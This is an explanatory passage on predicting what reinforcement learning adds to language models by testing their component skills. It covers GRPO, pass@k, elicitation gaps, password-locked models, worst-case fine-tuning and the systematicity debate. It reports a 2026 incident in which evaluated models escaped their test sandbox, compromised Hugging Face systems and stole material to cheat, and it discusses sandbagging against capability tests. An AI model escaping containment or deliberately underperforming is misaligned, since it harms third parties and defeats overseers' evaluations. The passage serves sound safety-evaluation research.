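# Predicting what reinforcement learning will add to a model by testing its component skills first

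## What does it mean to predict a capability from its component skills?

Predicting a capability from its component skills is a proposed way to test AI models early. A developer picks a task that would be dangerous if a model could do it, lists the skills it requires, and tests a model on each one separately, before the training that might combine them. If the model passes, the developer assumes that a later version may be able to do the whole task. The method is meant for large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, and responds to a change in how these models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains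 came largely from bigger models and more data. Testing a model only right after its initial training therefore misses a growing share of what the finished model can do.

A composite task requires several skills together, usually in sequence. A component skill, also called an "atomic skill" or "primitive" in papers, is one that the larger task requires and that a tester can check alone. Breaking into a computer network, for example, is a composite task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington research institute, relays OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The models used a previously unknown software flaw, gave themselves wider access rights, spread from one machine to others and took material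 that let them cheat on the test. An evaluator could write a separate exercise for each of those steps, but a model that passed every exercise might still be unable to carry out the whole intrusion.

### From base model to finished model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to solve tasks for reward. Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training.

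Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then training on a further 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. Developers call this second step mid-training. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but it usually means further training on more specialised data, shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. For Olmo 3's larger model, the stages through mid-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

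A model labelled "base" may already have seen examples of the behaviour that post-training is supposed to bring out, which matters to anyone testing it. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare for later stages, and calls the resulting model "Olmo 3 Base".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), a variant of SFT, the model generates the examples itself. It attempts a set of problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and training continues on the rest. Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own attempts, but it adjusts the model according to the reward each attempt receives. In one older form, a second model trained on human preferences sets the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"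 for a version that replaces this second model with a program, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. This suits mathematics and code, where a program can check answers.

### What a group of attempts can teach

One widely used method of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath's own training run. GRPO then gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

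A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.125, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

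*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts in a group fail as (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 1% and G = 8, that is 92%. The method in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. This saves computation but doesn't help the model learn the discarded problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other training statistics still look normal.

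There are ways around the problem. The zero arises because GRPO compares each attempt with its own group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that a fixed score, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, lets training use a group of failures by pushing the model away from the answers it tried. The proof assumes that the model has some initial chance of success. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model to write hints for problems on which every attempt fails. What a model learns from easier problems may also carry over, so a problem that provides no signal early in training can become solvable later. Still, under plain GRPO a model must produce a complete solution at least once before it can learn anything from a problem, so researchers also measure full-solution support, which is how often complete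 solutions turn up before reinforcement learning begins.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. The assessments that take the least effort compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. Others test for a "bottleneck", an ability, such as laboratory skill, without which experts think an attacker could not cause the harm. In the most demanding assessments, testers simulate long stretches of an attack from start to finish.

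A developer can run such tests on snapshots during training, on the finished model before release, or again after release. Early results are harder to interpret. The Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and it recommends running bottleneck tests on a model identical or very close to the one about to be released. But even before release, a model that acts autonomously can do damage inside the laboratory, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, and a thief could steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) during training. The Forum reports that some developers have begun breaking complex challenges into component skills to get earlier signals, but this work is exploratory, and the Forum offers no evidence that the signals are accurate.

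People use the word "uplift" for two quantities, which causes confusion here. One is the help a model gives a human user. Researchers measure it by giving a task to two groups of people, only one of which has the model. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

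The other quantity, more clearly called "capability gain", is the rise in a model's own performance from post-training. The two can differ because a person can combine skills that a model cannot combine itself. A model with strong separate skills but no ability to chain them might already help a competent user a good deal. Predicting what reinforcement learning will add means predicting capability gain, which a study of human users does not measure.

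### The argument and its rivals

The proposal is an inference from two premises:

1. The base model has the component skills that the composite task requires.
2. Post-training will combine those skills.

Therefore, the post-trained model will be able to perform the composite task.

A developer can check the first premise today, and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one way to do it. The tester breaks a correct solution into steps, gives the model the state of the problem just before each step, tells it which operation to perform, and records how often it performs that operation correctly. Qu then scores the model by its worst step, because one unreliable skill can block the whole solution. The test measures component coverage, meaning how reliably the model performs each required skill when tested alone.

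To predict a capability from its component skills, someone has to list those skills, and the list can be wrong. A problem may have several valid solutions that use different skills. The list may also leave out a skill that doesn't appear in any single step, such as choosing which step comes next.

The second premise is a forecast about training. It depends on the method, problems, reward and computing power, none of which a test of separate skills measures directly. The forecast can also be wrong. In Qu's experiments, two of three small models that performed both required operations almost perfectly gained nothing from GRPO on their combinations.

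Developers may also want to argue the reverse, that the finished model will be safe because a component skill is missing. That argument requires a different second premise, that post-training will not supply the skill. Supervised fine-tuning exists largely to supply skills, so a developer would have to know what the later training data contain.

There are two obvious alternatives to testing component skills. A developer can give the base model the whole task and count successes. This requires no list of skills and no theory of how they combine, but on a hard task the count may be zero. Or the developer can wait and test only the finished model. This measures the capability directly, subject to the elicitation gap (the finished model might do better still with better prompts, tools or training). But the result arrives after the developer has paid for the training and after any danger during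 training has passed. Component tests are worth running only if they provide useful information that testing the base model on the whole task misses, and provide it before the finished model can be tested.

### Counting successes with pass@k

The usual score for a whole task is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. The number of attempts matters because language models produce different answers on different tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex, an early programming model, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

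Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeds gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Averaging the result over problems gives the benchmark score.

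If a model succeeds on two of 64 attempts, the fraction of possible sets of eight attempts that contain no success is C(62, 8) / C(64, 8). This simplifies to (56 × 55) / (64 × 63), or about 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. Using the observed success rate, 2/64, to compute 1 − (1 − 2/64)^8 gives 0.22 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased and comes out too low on average.

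However, no formula can determine how low the success rate is when every attempt has failed. If all 64 attempts fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to 64, whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

### How a low score can hide strong components

Suppose a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and whose chances of success are independent. The probability p of completing the task is then the product of the steps' success rates. Even at 80% per step, the model completes the task only about 1% of the time, compared with about 36% at 95% per step. The table also gives the chance that a GRPO group of G = 8 attempts contains both successes and failures, using Xia and colleagues' formula, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

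| Success rate at each of 20 steps | Success on the whole task | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |

This is the best case for component tests. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time would both most likely score zero in 64 attempts at the whole task, though the second is far closer to success. Component tests would easily distinguish them. Modest gains on the parts can also produce a large jump on the whole task. A model that goes from 80% to 95% per step completes the task about thirty times as often, and it need not have learned anything new about combining skills.

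Chen and colleagues ran an early check on the shape of this curve. They made programming problems by chaining simple string operations, such as converting text to lowercase, from a set of thirteen. Each additional operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, which fits the product rule if the model gets each added step right a third to a half of the time. But this evidence comes from one weak model on artificial tasks, and a steady decline does not show that the model's success rate on a step within a chain equals its rate on the same step alone.

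The two rates probably differ often, partly because successes can cluster. If a model gets every step right on half the problems and every step wrong on the rest, it scores 50% on each step and 50% on the whole task, while the product rule predicts a whole-task success rate of one in a million.

Models can also recover from mistakes. If a model notices every failed step and gets one more try at the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its success rate over twenty steps rises from 1% to 44%. Noticing the failure is the hard part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as something leading systems still struggle with.

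Other factors lower the score on the whole task below the product of the component scores. In a chain, the model works from its own earlier output, which may be long, untidy or slightly wrong, and it must decide what to do next. Qu's component test gives the model a correct starting point and names the operation, so the component scores don't measure how well the model chooses the next step.

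## How much can post-training add to what an evaluation measured?

A model can fail a test even though it has every skill the test requires. Suppose it fails to break into a practice server. The tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a command line or stopped the run too early, in which case a better setup would raise the score without any change to the model. Or the model may know how to break in but refuse, or give careless answers out of habit. A little training may bring out this hidden skill. Or the model may be unable to break in until further training teaches it how. That counts as a new skill, even if the model only learns to chain two skills it already had separately.

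All three contribute to the elicitation gap, but a developer would use component tests to predict only the new skills. The other two are easy to mistake for learning because in every case someone works on the model and its score goes up. Common definitions don't separate the three. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as work that unlocks or enhances a model's latent abilities after training. The techniques include better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in a loop and feed it the results of its actions.

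### METR's experiment on GPT-4

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made an early attempt to measure the gap in March 2024. It ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each version worked as an agent, meaning that a scaffold let it repeatedly choose an action, such as running a command, and see the result.

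The base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did for METR's best agent.

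METR drew two lessons. Evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it, and once a developer has done that training competently, it seems hard to add much more. METR rightly called the second lesson tentative, since it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning.

The 5% figure is also uncertain. METR spent only a day or two trying to get good work out of the base model, and it included some groups of tasks only after seeing a related model succeed on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. More importantly for component tests, the experiment can't show where the gain came from. A base model that doesn't keep to the required action format will fail a task whatever it knows. OpenAI's training may have fixed the formatting, brought out existing skills, taught new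 ones, or some combination of these. METR would have needed to test the component skills separately to find out.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, since ten points on a mathematics benchmark may be worth more or less than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its score with some enhancement, such as a new tool. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing that would train a model to the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

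CEG = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a model than to train one.

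Davidson and colleagues worked from other papers' results, without running their own experiments, and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

A large compute-equivalent gain does not show that a model learned anything, because the unit measures the size of an improvement regardless of its source. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training, gave a gain of more than 26 on one benchmark, in the same range as Toolformer's.

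Developers can also make up for less training by running a model longer. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using a tenth of the training compute requires roughly 25 times as much compute when the model is used. This works only up to a point, because scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

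### Bigger budgets and better scaffolds

Some of the largest gaps that researchers measured in 2026 came from how long models were allowed to run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on short cybersecurity exercises as a "time horizon", here the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models' horizon rose from about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Nobody trained the models further, so the difference came entirely from the setup. METR's agents in 2024, by comparison, had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens.

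The gap varies a lot by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
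| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The models could also submit many answers, and on most of these benchmarks a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra tries, much as in pass@k. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 without it.

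The gains on software tasks are small partly because the token limits were already generous. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on such tasks by about 25%, but published tests often allow that many already. A model has no single elicitation gap, because the size of the gap depends on how well the first tester elicited the model's abilities.

Scaffolds can matter as much as token limits. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research and office tasks for AI assistants. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder tasks, or by 14 points if attempts that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. One scaffold had different tools from the others, which may explain some of the gap.

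In Starace's data, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives that prediction some support. Strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and beat its unaided score in all 72 runs, but the room for improvement shrank when the target model was stronger. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. A developer therefore can't safely assume that the gap will close by itself as models improve.

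If a developer tests the base model under a tight limit and the finished model under a loose one, the difference between the two scores will include the effect of the looser limit as well as the effect of reinforcement learning. Papers often omit the details needed to check for this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

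### Skills a model has but does not show

Hidden skills are harder to study, because a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether a skill is absent or just hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose.

The researchers say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself, so a tester may ask the model to answer as a professional translator would but may not paste in a dictionary. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. The researchers trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill by training the models without the password. Each model's score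 with the password showed how much skill there was to recover.

Training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also recovered performance in others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password.

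Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models stayed below their true level no matter how many examples were used. When the task was to explain bugs in code, the models stayed far below that level even with good examples.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with no examples, only a check of whether each answer was right. This usually recovered most of the skill in programming but did much worse in mathematics. Without the password, the locked model was imitating a small model that was very bad at mathematics, so training found few correct solutions to reward. The password still brought out the skill, so a model that fails to improve under reinforcement learning may nevertheless have the skill being trained.

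A large jump after a handful of examples suggests a hidden skill, since one example can't teach a model to program. Slow progress is ambiguous because the model could be learning the skill or already have it in a form that is hard to unlock. In a small artificial task, models whose skill was locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock it as models locked later. A follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, used a different way of hiding skills that better resists recovery. Prompting still revealed the skills on multiple-choice questions, but directly altering the model's internal activity did not.

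Greenblatt and colleagues say their method doesn't help to estimate gains from "very large fine-tuning runs that teach LLMs new capabilities". A developer who tests component skills before reinforcement learning is worried about such a run. The experiment shows that modest training can reveal capabilities a model already has. This helps set the starting point of a forecast but doesn't help predict what reinforcement learning will add.

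### Training an open model for the worst case

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and train the model further. OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and tried to make the model as capable as possible, once in biology and once in cybersecurity.

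In biology, scores rose substantially on several tests. The clearest case was a set of long-form questions on which the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. The trained model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had aimed some of the training at that weakness. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to the end of refusals, which had hidden skill the model already had.

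The training helped very little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a secret string, rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. On simulated networks, which require a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

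The model failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Few of the failures were specific to security. A tester who listed the steps of an attack and checked them one by one could easily miss all of these weaknesses.

OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI uses that label for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

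Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before the cybersecurity experiment began, so the researchers measured only the gain that remained, which isn't evidence that reinforcement learning adds little overall. METR's small final gain has the same explanation. Later models have done far better on multistep attacks. AISI tested seven models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Claude Mythos Preview has since completed both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. These models differ in pre-training as well as post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reinforcement learning contributed.

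Some 2026 results show gains from training on security tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training open-weight models improved their scores by an average of about 24% on a vulnerability benchmark and 10% on capture-the-flag exercises. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small model's scores on two tests of threat analysis by 5.8 and 9.7 points over its supervised version. The same training raised its scores on two general tests of multi-step questions by 36 and 45 points. The report credits both better instruction-following and better reasoning. If most of the gain came from instruction-following, the model may already have been able to answer the questions before this training.

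In practice, hidden skills are hard to tell from new ones, because a skill too rare to show up in a tester's few attempts will look new once training has made it reliable. *MiST* (2026) applied GRPO to a base model and to one that had gone through mid-training on cybersecurity. The mid-trained model was the better starting point, and reinforcement learning had to change its behaviour less. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning could refine behaviour that was "already partially present".

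### Can any test set an upper bound?

To make safety decisions, developers usually need to know that a model can't do something, or won't be able to after more training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no evaluation can establish this. Success on a test proves that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, scaffold or round of training.

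In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart also apply the argument to component skills. A system that narrowly fails every component test may look safe, yet it might reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt. They also doubt that warning signs will come in time, because the simpler skills and the dangerous capability could appear together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes current tests as not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

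This seems right as a claim about absolute ceilings, but a developer often needs only a weaker claim, that nobody with specified resources and methods will get the model past a certain level. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a bound is possible in principle for human misuse, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They think current evaluations fall well short of that.

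Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions for two uses of elicitation. The first is to bound what a human adversary could do with a model. The developer has a team of testers play the adversary, and the bound holds if the team has at least as much skill and labour as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for lone terrorists, but not for the entire machine-learning community.

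The second job is to set an upper bound on what the model itself might do in use but did not do in the test, perhaps because it was deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). One way is to train the model on similar tasks until it performs as well as it can. This works only if a model that would hold back in the test also holds back during training, and the training penalises and removes that behaviour. It can fail if humans can't recognise or demonstrate good performance, or if the model avoids trying its best strategies. The locked mathematics models in Greenblatt's experiment had a similar problem without any intent to deceive.

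Redwood's analysis covers only deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When they change, the developer has to test again. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant for security researchers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the variant before launch and put it in the same risk tier as the standard model, High, which is below Critical. The tiers are broad, so the two models could still differ a good deal. The Next Web noted that the variant did worse than the standard model on vulnerability discovery and report writing.

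Retesting works while a model stays on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them if a new method makes the model more dangerous. OpenAI's bound on gpt-oss therefore applied only to attackers using roughly the methods of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so even then a better-equipped attacker might have gone further.

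A developer about to start reinforcement learning on a base model is in a harder position, because it is about to change the model, probably using far more computing than an evaluator would. A short training run on the base model could bound what someone with a similar budget can get out of it today, but not what the full run will produce. For situations that change, Redwood suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring for them. A component test would be one kind of forecast.

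The alternative is to add a safety margin for later improvements, as both METR and Davidson and colleagues suggest. But someone has to decide how large the margin should be, and the measured gaps range from almost nothing on HealthBench to a sevenfold longer time horizon in cybersecurity. Both figures come from changing the setup around a finished model, so they don't help in deciding how much margin to leave for skills the model hasn't learned yet.

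## Does having the parts of a skill imply being able to combine them?

A developer who forecasts new skills from component tests needs some reason to expect that a model with the parts will be able to combine them. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about a closely related question, whether a mind that can handle one combination of parts must also be able to handle other combinations of the same parts. They call this property systematicity. The argument was originally about whether neural networks, the technology behind language models, could be a correct theory of the human mind.

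### The argument from systematicity

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two theories of the mind. On the classical theory, the mind works like a conventional computer program. It builds complex symbols out of simple ones, much as we use grammar to build sentences out of words, and what it does with a symbol depends on the symbol's structure. On the connectionist theory, the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them to fit statistical patterns in its experience.

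Their argument against the connectionist theory goes roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The classical theory explains this. Both thoughts have the same parts, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A neural network need not build its representations out of parts, so the connectionist theory gives no reason why the two abilities should go together.
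4. A network could imitate a classical system, but then the classical theory would describe the mind and the network would only be its hardware.

Therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that psychologists study.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn think most animals probably have similarly related abilities. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expect that it can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

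The second premise also depends on the assumption that a part contributes about the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Component tests depend on a similar assumption, that a skill works much the same way inside a long task as it does alone.

Another problem is that systematicity lets us infer one combination from another, while a component test has to let us infer a first combination from separate parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe vocabulary as a collection of basically independent capacities, which a speaker can pick up one at a time. A person could know the words "John", "loves" and "girl" without knowing any grammar. So even if thought were necessarily systematic, a tester would have to check the parts and check that the model could combine them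 in at least one case of the relevant form before inferring the rest.

Even then, the inference would be about what the model can do in principle. Most people can't make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it follows the rules of English. Fodor and Pylyshyn blame this on limited memory and attention, and point out that people often do better on difficult sentences with more time or with pencil and paper. A model that can chain two skills could likewise fail to chain thirty, or succeed only with a larger token budget.

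### Can a network have structure without symbols?

*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that this argument poses for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a classical system, they are not an alternative to such a system. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to avoid this dilemma by showing that a network can store the structure of a sentence without storing its words as separate symbols.

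Smolensky's method uses tensor products. It represents each word and each role in the sentence as a list of numbers. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved-one role is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying every number in a word by every number in its role produces a table. Adding the table for John as lover to the table for Mary as loved one gives a table with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). No single number in this table stands for John or Mary, but multiplying the table by the lover role gives back John, (1, 2), and multiplying it by the loved-one role gives back Mary, (3, 1).

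According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks can correctly process representations of sentences without first extracting their parts. If so, a system can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without containing anything that looks like a sentence.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this doesn't explain why minds are systematic. They argued that researchers can train a network to be systematic, but can also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so a network that turns out to be systematic is so only by luck. A proper explanation, in their view, would show that systematicity follows from the theory as a matter of natural law. Smolensky's later work also faced the other half of the dilemma. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) describes the lists of numbers in that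 work as encoding the tree structures of classical theory, which makes it easier to suspect that the network is really a classical system. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* argues that it isn't.

Fodor and McLaughlin have a point if the aim is to explain why all human minds are systematic. But a developer doesn't need to know whether networks in general must be systematic, as long as there is some way to find out whether a particular network is.

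### Classical systems offer no guarantee either

The strict standard is also a problem for the classical theory. Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that a programmer can write a classical system that recognises "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" by including a rule that allows "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. This program manipulates structured symbols as the classical theory requires, but its particular rules keep it from being systematic.

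This objection seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classicists could respond by weakening the standard until classical systems meet it and networks don't, but that nobody has yet made a convincing case for doing so. A tester therefore can't tell from the type of system whether a model can recombine its skills, because that depends on what the model has learned or what someone has built into it.

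In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) denies that language is systematic. If it were, any two words of the same kind would fit into the same sentences, and often they don't. English speakers say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". Sorting verbs into finer kinds until the exceptions disappear would make the claim of systematicity trivial, because with enough kinds any set of sentences counts as systematic.

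These examples count less against the claim about thought. Most listeners can work out what "Alice described Martha the book" means, and Johnson accepts that an ungrammatical sentence can have a clear meaning. Still, Johnson is right that the evidence for systematic thought was weak, since it was mostly an analogy with language and an appeal to what seems obvious. Even simple cases need care, because Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not the large sphere inside the small box.

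It is also hard for testers to tell whether two tasks require the same kind of combination. Suppose a model can find a flaw in a web server and write a program that exploits it. Doing this on a phone may require the same kind of combination with one part swapped, or a different kind. No agreed list of kinds settles this in advance, so the tester has to try the phone task as well.

The debate came to focus less on whether a system is systematic than on how systematic it is. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished several grades. A network meets the weakest if it recognises new sequences of familiar words. For strong systematicity, it must also recognise "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training. For the most demanding grade, it must also get the meaning right. A tester could apply the same grades to skills. Performing familiar steps in a new order is easier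 for a model than using a skill in a position where it has never had to use it before.

### Training a network to combine

Both sides of this debate had relied mainly on thought experiments. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave the same test to people and a neural network.

One experiment used a small invented language for describing rows of coloured circles. Some words named colours, so "dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one. Other words were operations. "Fep" meant showing the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" was three red circles. "Kiki" meant swapping what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was a blue circle followed by a red one. The 25 participants saw 14 instructions with their answers and then had to answer ten new ones. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember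 them.

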